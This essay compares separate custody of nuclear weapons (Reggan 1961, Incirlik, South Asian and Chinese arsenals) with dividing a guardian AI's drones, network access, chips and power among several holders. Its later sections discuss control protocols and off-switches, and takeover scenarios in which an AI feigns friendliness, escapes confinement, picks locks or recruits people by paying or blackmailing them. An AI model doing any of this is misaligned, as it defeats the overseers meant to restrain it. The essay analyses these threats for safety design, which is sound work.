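Control of the device was divided. The staff responsible for the test answered to the defence ministry and the atomic energy commission in Paris and depended on Algiers only for supplies. They stored the plutonium package 200 to 300 metres from the conventional explosives, and the mechanism for joining them was in the test tower some 50 kilometres away. The weak point was local defence, which came under the general commanding the Sahara region, and he joined the rebels.

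Paris told General Jean Thiry, who was in charge of the test, to fire the device as soon as possible. General Maurice Challe, a leader of the revolt and a fellow air force officer who knew Thiry well, told him to keep his "little bomb" for the rebels. Thiry gave Challe vague answers and hesitated, perhaps for a day. The loyalty of the troops at the site was also in doubt. Several hundred had come for an exercise to study how soldiers performed close to a nuclear explosion (Jadaliyya, 2022), and some openly sympathized with the revolt. The site's commander used the exercise as a pretext to keep the armoured units out in the desert.

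Thiry fired the device at 6:05 on the morning of 25 April. No one at Reggan knew that the generals in Algiers had given up four hours earlier.

Historians have disagreed ever since about whether France hurried the test to keep the device from the rebels. Donald Brennan claimed in 1968 that it did, in a two-page article that relied largely on one anonymous participant, according to Arms Control Wonk's *A Nuclear Coup* (2012). Brian Jenkins, a terrorism specialist at RAND, wrote in 2008 that French officials had convinced him the story was false. He may have softened his view since, because RAND's *A New Book from Brian Michael Jenkins* (2013) says the rebels "conceivably might have ended up with a nuclear device".

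Bruno Tertrais's chapter in the 2013 collection is the most careful reconstruction, and it doesn't fully support either version. The test was certainly hurried. The atomic energy commission had put it off until 1 May because the device wasn't ready, and President Charles de Gaulle brought it forward within hours of learning of the revolt. But three people close to de Gaulle remembered that he wanted to show the rebels and the world who was in charge. Tertrais argues that de Gaulle would have ordered the device destroyed immediately if he had feared its capture.

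At the site, the head of the technical team thought the rebels might use the device to bargain with Paris. Thiry went ahead in a sandstorm that would normally have stopped the test, and the explosion yielded roughly one kiloton instead of the expected 6 to 18. Paris probably hurried the test as a show of authority, and the men at the site were also glad to be rid of the bomb. Much of the evidence comes from participants' recollections decades later, and some of them had reputations to protect.

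Only a company of soldiers and a platoon of gendarmes guarded the device, but Tertrais estimates that seizing the site would have meant flying 1,000 to 1,500 men about a thousand miles south when the rebels needed every regiment loyal to them in the coastal cities. They would then have had to build a new way to assemble and detonate the device. He found no evidence that they planned any of this. The device would have been more useful to them as a symbol, which did not require it to work.

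Reggan also shows that a custodian about to lose control of a weapon can detonate it. Exploding the only device on the site meant that neither side could use it. A country with thousands of warheads in dozens of places doesn't have this option.

France later assigned a special unit of the gendarmerie, a police force with military status, to protect and escort its nuclear weapons and help ensure that nobody can use them without the president's order. The unit answers to the defence minister instead of the air force and navy commanders whose crews would deliver the weapons. This closes the gap at Reggan, where the local general controlled the site's defence. The arrangement would not help if the defence minister were one of the plotters, as Yazov was, and France has had no similar revolt to test it.

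### American weapons in Greece and Turkey

American custody of weapons in allied countries has been through two crises since Harold Agnew met the sentry with the carbine. In July 1974, Turkey invaded Cyprus after a Greek-backed coup there. Greece and Turkey, both NATO members with American nuclear weapons on their soil, came close to war. The United States took bombs off alert aircraft in both countries and moved warheads from Greek air-defence missile sites into storage. Many weapons had no coded locks, so much depended on whether small American detachments could remove them without a fight. Neither host tried to stop them. The custodians had a chain of command that ran to Washington, and they used it early, while both allies still had reasons to cooperate.

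The second crisis was at Incirlik, a Turkish air base where outside analysts thought the United States kept about 50 nuclear bombs in vaults under the floors of aircraft shelters. During the July 2016 coup attempt, tanker aircraft from the base refuelled fighters supporting the plotters. The government arrested the base's Turkish commander, closed the airspace around it and cut off its outside power for about a week, while the Americans ran their part of the base on generators.

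There is no public evidence that anyone tried to reach the bombs at Incirlik. A raider would have had to get past American guards and open a vault, and the bomb inside would have had a coded lock. The case is still worrying because the officer responsible for the base around the vaults was among those accused of joining the coup, and because outside help depended partly on the Turkish authorities. The guards only had to hold out until reinforcements arrived, but reinforcements would have needed to enter closed Turkish airspace.

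### Warheads in pieces

Some states with small arsenals went further than the Soviet Union and kept their weapons in parts. According to Narang, South Africa kept its six weapons disassembled and required representatives of the political leadership, the military and the scientists all to take part in assembling one. The delay was acceptable because South Africa did not plan to fight with the weapons. If it faced defeat, it would reveal or test one to try to force the United States to come to its aid. The apartheid government dismantled the weapons before it left power, without ever having tested the assembly rule.

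After its nuclear tests of 1998, India divided its arsenal among three institutions. The civilian atomic energy establishment kept the nuclear cores, the defence research organization kept the rest of the warhead, and the armed forces had the missiles and aircraft, so none of them could use a weapon alone. This resembles the American system of the late 1940s, but the Indian civilians had skills as well as legal title, since the scientists who looked after the cores had also made them. India promises not to use nuclear weapons first and plans to retaliate after absorbing an attack, so slow assembly was less of a disadvantage for India than it would have been for Pakistan.

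Pakistan wants its weapons to deter an invasion by a stronger conventional army. It too has kept warheads apart from missiles in peacetime, but it would have to join them early in a crisis. Narang expects that if India mobilized, Pakistan would fit warheads to its short-range Nasr missiles and send them towards the front, where the crews might face few or no physical barriers to firing. He infers this from Pakistan's strategy and the statements of its retired officers, because nobody outside the country knows exactly what controls the missiles have. Separate storage suits peacetime, when Pakistan has little reason to expect a surprise attack and good reason to worry about extremists and thieves, but it would do little to stop a nervous battery commander from firing once the warheads were fitted.

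In Pakistan, too, custody is divided largely within the armed forces. When the military ruler Zia ul-Haq died in 1988, the new president kept the nuclear programme's secret files instead of giving them to the prime minister, and in 1993 he passed them to the military. A body chaired by the prime minister has formal authority over the arsenal, but Sokolski and Tertrais report that few people doubt the military would make the final decision.

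A constitutional amendment of November 2025 further concentrated authority on the military side. It abolished the post of chairman of the joint chiefs of staff and made the army chief head of all the armed forces. It also created the post of commander of the national strategic command, to be filled by an army officer whom the prime minister appoints on the army chief's recommendation. As far as is publicly known, the amendment moved no warheads. But the officer in charge of nuclear forces now owes his post to the army chief, so people who might have been separate keyholders have a common superior. This makes a plot by junior officers no easier, but it leaves fewer people who could block a decision by the army chief.

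China's crisis came early in its nuclear history, during the Cultural Revolution, when its nuclear research centre split into factions. In October 1966 the new missile force fired a missile with a live nuclear warhead over populated areas, in a test that some observers regarded as unauthorized. Around the end of that year the Communist Party's leader in Xinjiang is believed to have hinted that he might seize the nuclear test site there. The Jordan Times' *Nuclear weapons in civil war zones* credits the government with protecting the sites effectively. That may be right, but it is hard to judge because the threat itself is known mostly from indirect reports.

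China later concentrated its warheads in a central storage system with its own transport and inspection units, and Narang places it among the states that would wait longest before handing over the ability to fire. However, the storage system belongs to the missile force, so it keeps warheads away from the launch brigades but leaves the force's commander in charge of both warheads and missiles.

### Canisters, submarines and silos

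Newer weapons are making it harder to keep warheads separate from missiles. A modern land-based missile often travels in a sealed canister, which protects it from the weather and lets the crew fire it within minutes. The crew would lose much of this speed if they had to wait for a warhead and fit it first. A submarine on patrol must carry its warheads, because returning to port for them during a war would give up the concealment that justifies having the submarine.

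India sent its first ballistic missile submarine on patrol in 2018 and commissioned a second in 2024. In September 2025 it test-fired the Agni-Prime, a canister missile, from a launcher on a train. The government does not say whether any canister missiles have warheads fitted in peacetime. Civilian custody of the submarines' weapons presumably ends whenever the submarines sail armed. It may also have ended for some missiles on land, but may well survive for bombs and older missiles.

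China has also had missile submarines at sea, and it has built more than 300 new missile silos. American officials estimated in December 2025 that it had probably loaded missiles into more than 100 of them. Those missiles may not have warheads, but a country that wants to launch before incoming missiles land, as American officials believe China does, has to keep warheads on its missiles. China's central stores are therefore likely to hold a shrinking share of the warheads for its ready force. Pakistan has moved the least away from separate custody. It is preparing submarine-launched missiles but is not known to run regular nuclear patrols, and Narang notes that sending such a submarine out would probably mean giving its crew the ability to fire.

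These states are repeating the choice that the United States made in the 1950s, for much the same reasons. Locks, split codes and two-person rules can replace only some of the protection lost when a scientist in another city no longer holds the core.

### When the separation held

The cases suggest four conditions under which separate custody can restrain a wielder.

For separate custody to work, the means have to be scarce, meaning that the wielder cannot quickly make or buy more. Ukraine could not produce new warheads, and the rebels in Algeria had one device within reach. Scarcity also makes guarding easier, because a state can concentrate its best troops on a few places. But the fewer the weapons, the more an enemy gains by destroying the store.

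Custodians must be able to hold off a sudden attempt to seize the weapons. The unit at Baku needed trenches and a few hours to do so, and the rebels' distance from Reggan protected the site more than its guards did. Custodians can also disable the weapon or remove it, if they have permission in advance or are bold enough to act without it.

The holder needs its own chain of command, and that chain must not end with the person the holder is supposed to restrain. The Soviet directorate was organized separately but still seems to have obeyed the plotters. In Ukraine, by contrast, the custodians' ties to Moscow delayed their change of sides by up to a year. Such loyalty can also be a problem, since from Kyiv's point of view those custodians were obeying a foreign government.

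Finally, someone must be able to help and have time to do so. The French revolt lasted only a few days, and the loyal side had a government, a television audience and most of the army. The locks on the weapons in Ukraine gave diplomats many months to work. Outsiders may be able to do much less in a faster crisis. Jenkins warns that loyalties in a divided army are fluid, that foreigners will have trouble understanding events, and that any intervention to secure the weapons would be unlikely to succeed.

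| Case | Means scarce for the wielder | Holder hard to overrun | Independent chain of command | Time for help | Strength of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algeria, 1961 | Yes | Mainly by distance | Partly | Yes | Real revolt, no known attempt on the device |
| Greece and Turkey, 1974 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Custodians acted, nobody resisted |
| Baku, 1990 | Yes | Barely | Yes | Barely | Near miss, thin evidence |
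| Soviet coup, 1991 | No | Irrelevant | No | No | Real test, which the custodians seem to have failed |
| Ukraine, 1991 to 1994 | Yes | No | At first | Yes | Real test, well documented |
| Incirlik, 2016 | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Unclear | Near miss, no known attempt |

The entries are rough judgements, and another reader could draw up a different list of conditions from so few cases. In his preface to the 2013 collection, Henry Sokolski doubts that specific policies can be drawn from the episodes, because each depended on the technology of its time and on individuals whose intentions nobody can now establish.

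Only the Soviet coup and Ukraine tested separate custody directly, with different results. In Moscow the custodians apparently yielded within a day because the order came from their own minister. In Ukraine the separation lasted long enough for a settlement, though Ukraine never made an all-out effort to use the warheads it had. Custody held in the other cases, but the attempts to break it were weak, doubtful or absent, so these cases provide little evidence of whether it would stop a determined and skilled force.

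## Dividing a guardian AI's physical means among separate holders

The Soviet warheads of 1991 had custodians, although those custodians answered to one of the plotters. The best-known sketches of a guardian AI include no custodians and connect the AI directly to the machines it would use, relying on its goals to keep it from misusing them.

### What a guardian AI would do

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a system somewhat more intelligent than people that would keep dangerous technology in check for up to 200 years while humanity worked out how to create much more powerful AI safely. He argued that technical progress lets ever smaller groups do ever greater damage, that nobody can halt this progress, and that people will become less and less able to monitor it. His "AI Nanny" would receive data from worldwide surveillance, control a large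 force of robots, and be linked to robot factories, self-driving cars and the automation systems of homes and other buildings.

The safeguards in Goertzel's sketch are all goals. The Nanny would have strong inhibitions against changing its goals, rapidly changing its own intelligence, or doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance. Goertzel accepts that nobody can specify such goals perfectly. He would add a goal of being open to thoughtful people who think the system has misread its instructions, but he admits that it might misread this goal too. If it did, nobody in the sketch could withhold the robots from it.

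A journal version of the idea, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also considers a guardian that would hold back superintelligence forever. Any separate custody of its machines would then have to be permanent, whereas the AEC held most American warheads for only about eleven years.

Eliezer Yudkowsky described a more extreme guardian, the "Sysop", in *Creating Friendly AI* (2001). It would be a superintelligence that ran all the matter in the solar system, much as an operating system runs a computer. It would do whatever people asked unless the request broke one of a few basic rules, such as those against killing someone or taking more than one's share of resources. He called it a "living peace treaty with the power to enforce itself". Separate custody would remove that power, but it could only apply to a guardian that still depended on machines controlled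 by others, because a custodian would have nothing to withhold from a Sysop that already controlled all matter.

### The argument for dividing the means

The case for giving a guardian's actuators to other holders rests on four premises:

1. The guardian cannot do the worst harm without actuators that others hold.
2. The holders can release the actuators in time for the guardian to do its job.
3. The holders do not gain a dangerous power of their own.
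4. The holders can get the actuators back afterwards.

If all four are true, a guardian that misread its mandate would have to ask for the means to act on its mistake, and a guardian doing its proper job would still get what it needed. The argument also depends on the locks working against a superintelligence and on the holders being able to recognize a bad request. Both assumptions are doubtful, and the arrangement has other difficulties even if they are true.

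### Actuators and their possible holders

A guardian would need several kinds of means, and each suits a different holder. One possible division is this:

| Means | Possible holders | What release would involve | What a holder cannot take back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and drones | Several armed forces, or an international force | Unlocking a set number for one target and period | Damage already done, and drones that do not return |
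| Network access | Network operators | Opening a connection to named systems | Anything the guardian has already sent |
| Factories | The firms or states that own them | Approving one production order and delivering materials for it | Products that have left the factory |
| Computing power | Data-centre operators and chip makers | Approving a computing task or renewing a chip's licence | The results of the computation |
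| Electricity | Grid operators | Continuing the supply, up to a limit | Energy in batteries and fuel for generators |

Drones and other weapons most resemble the nuclear case. A depot can store drones without batteries or ammunition, much as India kept its nuclear cores apart from the rest of its warheads. Factories need closer attention because they can make more actuators. A holder who approves an order for a hundred inspection robots also has to check that the factory makes that number and type of robot.

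A guardian completely cut off from the network would be useless, since it could not watch for threats or ask for help. Engineers can build one-way links that carry sensor data in but no commands out. The guardian would then normally need only a narrow outgoing channel to the holders, which they could agree to widen.

A guardian would use computing power to think as well as to act. If a holder withheld half of the guardian's chips, the guardian might become worse at noticing threats. The holders could therefore guarantee it enough computing power for routine monitoring and require a vote for larger tasks, such as designing new machines.

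A locked drone stays in its depot until somebody releases it, but electricity normally flows until somebody cuts it off, so the holders of the electricity supply would be deciding when to stop the guardian and would need a separate voting rule. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) suggests that some AI systems should shut down only if all their overseers agree, and others if any one overseer orders it. If any one holder can stop the guardian, a single honest holder can halt it when it is dangerous, but a criminal can also switch off everyone's protection by bribing a single holder.

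### Published designs for shared control

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, has the most detailed rules for military AI of these proposals. The report focuses mainly on coups plotted by humans. Today, anyone plotting a coup must win over soldiers, or at least keep them from resisting, but robots that replaced soldiers might obey one person. Forethought therefore recommends that no one person control too many fully autonomous weapons, and describes two ways to do this.

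In one arrangement, junior officers each command a small group of weapons, so a general can use a large force only through human subordinates. In another, a large group of weapons can act together, but several people must approve its orders before they take effect. Larger changes of objective could require more approvals, and a court might be able to veto unlawful orders.

Joint approval seems better suited to a guardian than separate command. Passing the guardian's requests through dozens of officers would disrupt the fast coordination that makes a superintelligence useful. Joint approval leaves that coordination intact once the holders have agreed. Separate command also depends on junior officers refusing bad orders, and the experience of missile crews gives little reason to expect that.

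Forethought also wants several companies to make autonomous weapons, so that no one company could carry out a coup by building hidden loyalties into its products. This would not help if all the companies relied on AI from the same developer, so several AI developers should also supply the systems that design and pilot the weapons. The equivalent rule for a guardian is that neither it nor its developers should write the software for the locks. Otherwise the guardian might be able to open them without the holders' vote.

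Forethought's last safeguard is a remote off-switch under human control. The report recommends that engineers hard-code the switch, because a neural network trained to obey a stop command might not obey it in a situation unlike its training.

Forethought tentatively suggests that autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens, which would leave human soldiers to deal with any human uprising. A guardian with a worldwide mandate would have no foreign territory, so the rule would have to be adapted. For instance, its machines might be allowed to disable equipment but not to injure people, and human police would make any arrests.

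*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) proposes joint approval for large computing tasks. Certain AI chips would begin such a task only after every required party had signed it cryptographically. These parties might include regulators, independent auditors or an international body. A related proposal would give each chip a digital licence that a regulator renews periodically. If the licence expired, the chip would slow down or stop.

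Computing power suits separate custody in some respects. Advanced chips are physical objects that a custodian can count, and only a few firms can perform some of the manufacturing steps. The trained model is much harder to guard because anyone with access can copy it. But Sastry and colleagues point out that better algorithms steadily reduce the computing power needed for a given level of performance. A computing allowance that keeps a guardian weak one year may not do so a few years later.

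They cite permissive action links (PALs) as a precedent and describe them as locks that require several authorized people, but a PAL by itself requires only the right code. The Atomic Energy Commission is a closer precedent because it was outside the military and could refuse to release nuclear capsules, but its history is less encouraging.

In 2024 Sastry and colleagues called multiparty control speculative and thought only extreme scenarios might justify it. They also warned that engineers had not yet worked out how to secure such mechanisms against attack. The SL5 draft standard of 2026 is more modest. It requires two people to approve an operation on a model, but both can work for the company that owns the model.

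Critch and Krueger consider shared control over whether an AI system runs at all. Two institutes that distrust each other might give each other some control over how they use a new technology. In the simplest version, a computer starts only after several users enter passwords. Because someone might break into the computer, the institutes might prefer to keep the system's physical components in different places. Of these proposals, this is the closest to storing a bomb's core apart from its casing, except that the divided object is the AI itself. A guardian divided this way could not even monitor threats without the holders' continuous cooperation, so dividing its actuators seems more practical.

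### A forbidden laboratory

To see how a release might work, suppose a treaty bans a certain kind of engineered virus, and five bodies in different countries jointly control a depot of 400 interceptor drones.

1. The guardian notices purchases and electricity use that suggest someone is making the virus in an industrial building. It estimates that the first batch will be ready in two days.
2. It sends all five holders the same request, with its evidence. It asks for twelve interceptors for six hours, to cut the building's power and seal its doors and vents.
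3. The holders check the evidence separately. One sends an inspector to look at the site, and another examines customs records.
4. Three holders approve the request by adding digital signatures to its exact text. The depot's lock checks the signatures and releases twelve interceptors.
5. The interceptors seal the building, and local police go in.
6. After six hours the interceptors stop accepting the guardian's commands and fly back to the depot. Staff count them, remove their batteries and lock them up again.

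With this rule, no two holders can release the interceptors by themselves, and the guardian can still act if two are absent or opposed. The holders' separate sources reduce the risk that a common cause, such as a false report from the guardian, will mislead several of them at once.

A signature on a numbered request approves only that request, whereas a code still works after its first use. The guardian could not use the signature later or against a different building.

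The lock can enforce some terms better than others. It can easily count the interceptors. A clock can enforce the time limit, and a battery with only six hours' charge gives some protection if the clock fails. Each interceptor can carry a positioning device that keeps it within a set area, though someone might feed the device false signals. But no simple device can distinguish an interceptor sealing a vent from one doing far more harm to the people inside. To guard against such harm, the holders would have to rely on tools too weak for serious misuse, or on observers at the site.

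The six-hour limit could also force the interceptors to leave while the police were still removing virus samples. A longer limit would reduce this risk but give a guardian that had misled the holders more time to do harm. The holders could instead keep the period short and vote on extensions, provided the building stayed safely sealed if the interceptors left before the vote.

### When the threat is faster than the holders

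The holders can deliberate only for the time left before the harm, minus the time needed to unlock the interceptors and fly them to the target. If unlocking takes ten minutes and the flight takes two hours, the holders in the example have almost 46 hours. If the guardian finds the laboratory only three hours before a courier leaves with the virus, they have 50 minutes. If the threat is a missile that will land in half an hour, the interceptors would arrive too late even if the holders agreed at once.

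This is the always/never dilemma again, and a plotter who knows how long the holders usually take will try to finish sooner.

Placing depots closer to likely targets would save flying time. If the flight in the courier example took 20 minutes instead of two hours, the holders would have two and a half hours to decide. But it would also mean more depots with fewer guards at each, and some would be in countries whose governments might seize them. The United States faced the same difficulty when it spread its bombs among allied air bases.

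The holders could also predelegate authority by leaving a few interceptors unlocked for stated emergencies. Eisenhower predelegated authority for air defence in 1956. The arrangement is least dangerous if the unlocked devices have few other uses, as with interceptors that can destroy a missile in flight but cannot hit anything on the ground. A small stock also limits the damage if the guardian starts treating too many situations as emergencies, since it would soon run out of interceptors.

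Alternatively, each holder could use its own AI to answer urgent requests in seconds. There would still be several votes, but AIs would cast them instead of people. The votes would also give little protection if the AIs had the same developer or relied on the same data. Forethought's rule about multiple developers would therefore have to apply to the holders' AIs as well as to the weapons.

Any of these measures might be sensible, but the American record suggests they would grow. After each narrow escape, somebody could reasonably argue that a few more interceptors should stay unlocked. A limit on the unlocked stock might slow this growth if the holders could raise it only by a larger vote than an ordinary release requires.

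### Withholding means and taking them back

A holder can protect the public by doing nothing before it releases the means, but afterwards it has to act against a wielder that has them, which is much harder. Designers can make this easier by making the return of the means automatic, as in the laboratory example, but they have to decide what should happen when communications fail.

An off-switch stops the machines when a holder sends a signal, so they keep running if someone jams that signal. With an expiring licence, the machines stop unless the holders keep renewing it, so jamming shuts them down. The off-switch is therefore better for ensuring that the machines always work when needed, and the expiring licence is better for ensuring that they never work without the holders' consent. Sastry and colleagues warn that criminals or a misaligned AI could abuse any mechanism for disabling chips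 remotely.

An expiring licence seems right for weapons, since an interceptor that stops too early will usually do less harm than one that nobody can stop. An off-switch may be better for the computers the guardian uses for monitoring, because an attacker could otherwise shut them down just by jamming the licence renewals.

Some releases are permanent, because closing the guardian's connection does not recall a design it has already sent to a thousand laboratories. Access to a factory can also have lasting effects, since a guardian that can build its own interceptors may no longer need the holders'. Holders should therefore be more willing to lend a dozen interceptors for six hours than to open a factory for a week, even if the interceptors look more threatening.

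The holders also need to be able to discuss taking back the means without the guardian finding out. Critch and Krueger describe an overseer who suspects that an AI system has gone wrong but is afraid to propose a shutdown, because if the other overseers refuse and the system finds out, it may make a later shutdown more difficult. Ordinary security measures might be enough to keep such discussions secret from most systems, but they would be much less reliable against Goertzel's Nanny, which would have access to surveillance systems worldwide.

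Taking back the means also becomes harder as people grow dependent on the guardian. If the same system prevented attacks and ran hospitals, the holders could not cut off its electricity without endangering patients. Critch and Krueger see this as a general argument against building AI systems whose sudden shutdown would cause widespread harm. It is also a good reason to keep a guardian's mandate narrow. Goertzel's Nanny would help abolish disease and scarcity as well as prevent disasters, which would make it far harder to switch off.

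### Holders with a veto

Joint control can give each holder the power to block what everyone else wants. Sastry and colleagues raise this objection to their own proposal, noting that well-meant efforts to give many groups a veto have sometimes blocked desirable progress, including progress towards the goals the vetoes were meant to serve. Critch and Krueger add that holders might shut down a shared system so often that it becomes useless. A holder could also threaten a shutdown to extract concessions.

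Under a three-of-five rule, no single holder has a veto, since three would have to refuse to block an operation. But if each holder controls a different kind of means, and an operation needs all of them, any one holder can stop it. Suppose one body holds the interceptors, another holds the network connection, and three others hold the factories, the chips and the electricity respectively. If each body has an independent 5% chance of being unavailable, about 23% of proper requests will fail. Avoiding this requires several holders for each kind of means, which makes the arrangement more expensive and harder to run.

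Holders may also act as a bloc. Three allied governments among the five could release interceptors against a rival's laboratory and refuse to release them against one of their own. Barring each government from voting on sites in its own territory would help a little, but its allies could still vote to protect those sites. Critch and Krueger suggest that access to a shutdown mechanism should be revocable if there are signs of abuse, but a bloc that controlled the decision to revoke access could expel its opponents.

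How much a veto matters depends on which mistake would be worse. If the holders wrongly block an operation, the world is about as exposed to that threat as it would be without a guardian. If they wrongly allow one, the guardian may do harm that nobody else could do. The case for vetoes is therefore strong while the guardian is unproven and the threats are limited. It is much weaker when a virus could kill most of humanity, because no mistake by the guardian is likely to be much worse than that.

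It may also be impossible to establish a guardian without vetoes. Critch and Krueger expect that any system able to monitor and intervene for global safety would face strong pressure to share control of it among many countries, and that it might never exist if those countries could not agree. A government might accept a guardian that it could help to stop, even if it would never accept one under a rival's command.

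### Holders who use the means themselves

A body with enough drones to enforce a treaty also has enough to attack somebody. Dividing the drones equally among several holders does not necessarily remove this danger. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson suggested that a plotter who secretly controlled a tenth of an automated force could succeed if the rest stayed inactive. If five holders had equal shares, each would have a fifth, which is twice as much.

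Joint approval could make this worse. If one holder bypassed the lock on its own drones, the remaining drones would stay locked until three of the other four holders agreed to release them. A plotter would benefit from having most of the force inactive.

It is better for no holder to have a complete weapon. One organization could keep the drones, another the batteries, and a third the power to approve a release. As with nuclear weapons, the people who approve releases are the safest holders, because a digital signature is harmless without a drone. Splitting the parts brings back some of the veto problem, since whoever holds the drones or the batteries could block a release by withholding them. Several depots in different countries should therefore hold each part.

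Designers could also build interceptors that need the guardian's guidance to work well, so that the guardian and the holders depend on each other. The protection would be only partial, because a holder could install ordinary software capable of flying a drone. But the holder's improvised force would probably be less effective than one coordinated by a superintelligence, and converting it would take time, which would give the other holders a chance to react.

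### Machines that can become weapons

Separate custody of weapons does little good if the guardian controls machines that it can turn into weapons. Most of the machines in Goertzel's sketch are for peaceful uses, such as service robots, teaching robots and self-driving cars. But a car can run people over, and a factory that builds delivery drones can probably build armed ones.

Forethought therefore argues that oversight should depend on what machinery could produce rather than what its owner intends. If someone could quickly and discreetly switch an autonomous factory from making general-purpose robots to making military ones, the factory needs safeguards against that. The same applies to a group of robots that could quickly become a fighting force.

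This is the right test, but it covers a large part of a modern economy, and five holders cannot vote on every delivery. They could instead limit how many machines the guardian may direct at one time, since a hundred vans are much less dangerous than a million. They could also keep custody of whatever makes conversion quick, such as explosives, weapon mounts and the factory tools for making them. For each kind of machine, the holders would need to know how long conversion takes and how soon they would notice it. Weekly inspections would give them time to respond to a conversion that takes a month, but they would have to treat a machine that needs only a software update as a weapon from the start.

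A guardian with a narrow mandate could avoid much of this difficulty. It would need sensors, computers and, occasionally, interceptors, but not permanent control of cars, household robots or most factories. A guardian that also ran the economy would need all of these every day, and the holders could not withhold them without bringing ordinary life to a halt.

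## Whether a superintelligence could bypass the locks or find other means

Dividing custody of a guardian's actuators restrains the guardian only if it must get them from the holders. A superintelligence might open the depot itself or get similar machines elsewhere. If it could do either reliably, the holders would restrain only a guardian willing to wait for their votes, which is the kind that least needs restraining.

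### The case that separation is unenforceable

The case rests on four premises:

1. Every complex system has a flaw that leads to its actuators.
2. A superintelligence would find the flaw.
3. It would use the flaw before anyone could respond.
4. If the locks held anyway, it could build or take over other means.

Anyone defending separate custody has to answer two arguments. The first is that the guardian could bypass the locks, which is true only if the locks have a flaw, the guardian finds it, and the attack is quick. The second is that the guardian could do without the means the locks protect, in which case even good locks would not help.

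The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* (2014) that an AI could become better at strategically important tasks than the rest of civilization combined. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to that part of the book, summarizes the takeover he imagines. Researchers build an AI that helps to improve itself and gradually does most of this work. It then prepares in secret by making a long-term plan, pretending to be friendly and, if necessary, escaping human control. It acts openly only after these preparations.

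Bostrom sorts safeguards into limits on what an AI can do and ways of shaping what it wants. Separate custody is a limit on what it can do. According to an article from the IEET, an institute for the ethics of new technology, he thinks developers would have to put either kind in place before the AI became superintelligent, because afterwards it might be impossible to constrain. *TheCentralArgument Map*, a university seminar's diagram of his book's argument, gives a stronger version of his conclusion, that only shaping the AI's motives has a chance of preventing a takeover. He expects an AI confined to a "box" to get out eventually, partly because people are "not secure systems", as Reason's *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?* quotes him.

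Yudkowsky made a more physical version of the argument in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008). He compared an AI's path to power to an intruder combining several small weaknesses in a computer system to gain complete control. If one path were blocked, the AI would try another, looking for "rapid infrastructure", meaning a way to act on the world quickly and at large scale.

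Yudkowsky thought it physically possible to build a mind that ran a million times faster than a human brain and so did a year's thinking in 31 seconds. If a custodian took an hour to answer an alarm, such a mind could do more than a century of human thinking about its next move. A common objection is that it could still act only as fast as the equipment it controlled. Yudkowsky replied that it would put all its ingenuity into finding the quickest way to get faster equipment.

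As an illustration, Yudkowsky imagined an AI ordering molecules from commercial laboratories, getting a person to combine them, and using the result to build better and better molecular machines. He guessed that this might take about a week, but admitted that he had only thought the scenario up and did not know what the fastest path would be. The scenario is a fair way to argue that other paths may exist, but it gives little reason to believe that this one would work in a week.

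In *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that an AI connected to the internet could do whatever a remote worker or hacker can. It could also get people to act for it by paying, tricking, blackmailing or simply asking them, much as crime bosses have run their businesses from prison. They think it could take control of robots, or might need only a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory.

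Some versions of the case don't depend on superintelligence. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that AI systems about as capable as people could win by quickly coming to rival humanity in numbers and resources. Locks designed to stop one brilliant intruder would then have to withstand millions of competent ones working on them at the same time.

### Luuk's reply

Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at Pfizer and the University of Tartu, disputes the bypass argument in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026). He thinks an agent also needs control to do what the argument attributes to intelligence alone. By control he means the actions an agent can carry out with its present permissions, tools and physical access. An agent with no way to act or communicate changes nothing, however brilliant it is. A ruler needs only ordinary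 ability to do enormous harm if he inherits a police state.

Luuk expresses this as a sum. If I, K and C stand for intelligence, knowledge and control, each on a scale from 0 to 1, an agent's competence is

I × K × C + K × C + C.

The terms stand for what the agent can discover and then use, what it can do with existing know-how, and what it can do through access alone. Control (C) appears in every term, so competence is zero without it. With complete knowledge, competence is 2C for an agent with no intelligence and 3C for one with the maximum, so even the largest possible rise in intelligence increases competence by only half. These numbers depend on how Luuk wrote the sum, which he offers as bookkeeping, not as a measured law. The sum also takes C as given, whereas Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue that a superintelligence would use its intelligence to increase C.

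Luuk addresses that point separately by asking what a sudden catastrophe would require. The agent must have the necessary knowledge or get it quickly, quickly use it to gain control of something dangerous, and then misuse that control. He distinguishes three routes. A dangerous device may already exist behind a narrow barrier, the whole attack may be digital, or the agent may first have to invent something. He thinks a sudden catastrophe is least plausible by the third route, because experiments take time however clever the experimenter is. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964, for example, but did not detect it until 2012.

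Locked interceptors in a depot are dangerous devices behind a narrow barrier. The guardian would not have to invent anything, so the slowness of experiments gives the holders little protection. They have to rely on Luuk's other argument, about the barrier itself.

Luuk uses the term "universal exploitability premise" for the claim that every complex system has a fatal flaw that a superintelligence will find. He accepts that if the premise is true, limits on control are ultimately futile and only the AI's goals can protect people. But he denies that the premise follows from superintelligence. A quick bypass requires a flaw, the information and access needed to exploit it, and enough time to act before the defenders respond. Whether an agent has all of these depends on the system it is attacking. He would therefore have designers put physical steps, such as keys, between an AI and anything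 dangerous, and require approval from several people through separate channels. He expects the approval requirement to limit what persuasion can achieve as well.

Yudkowsky thought something like separate custody would work if the first powerful AI could not cause a catastrophe alone and institutions could reliably tell friendly AIs from unfriendly ones. People could then lend power to the friendly ones and take it back. But he thought people could no more decide whether a single AI was capable of such damage than they could choose the speed of light. Luuk thinks this depends a good deal on what people connect the AI to. Both are probably partly right, since designers can decide who holds the interceptors but not how much a superintelligence could do with a telephone line and a bank account.

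### A simulation of required approvals

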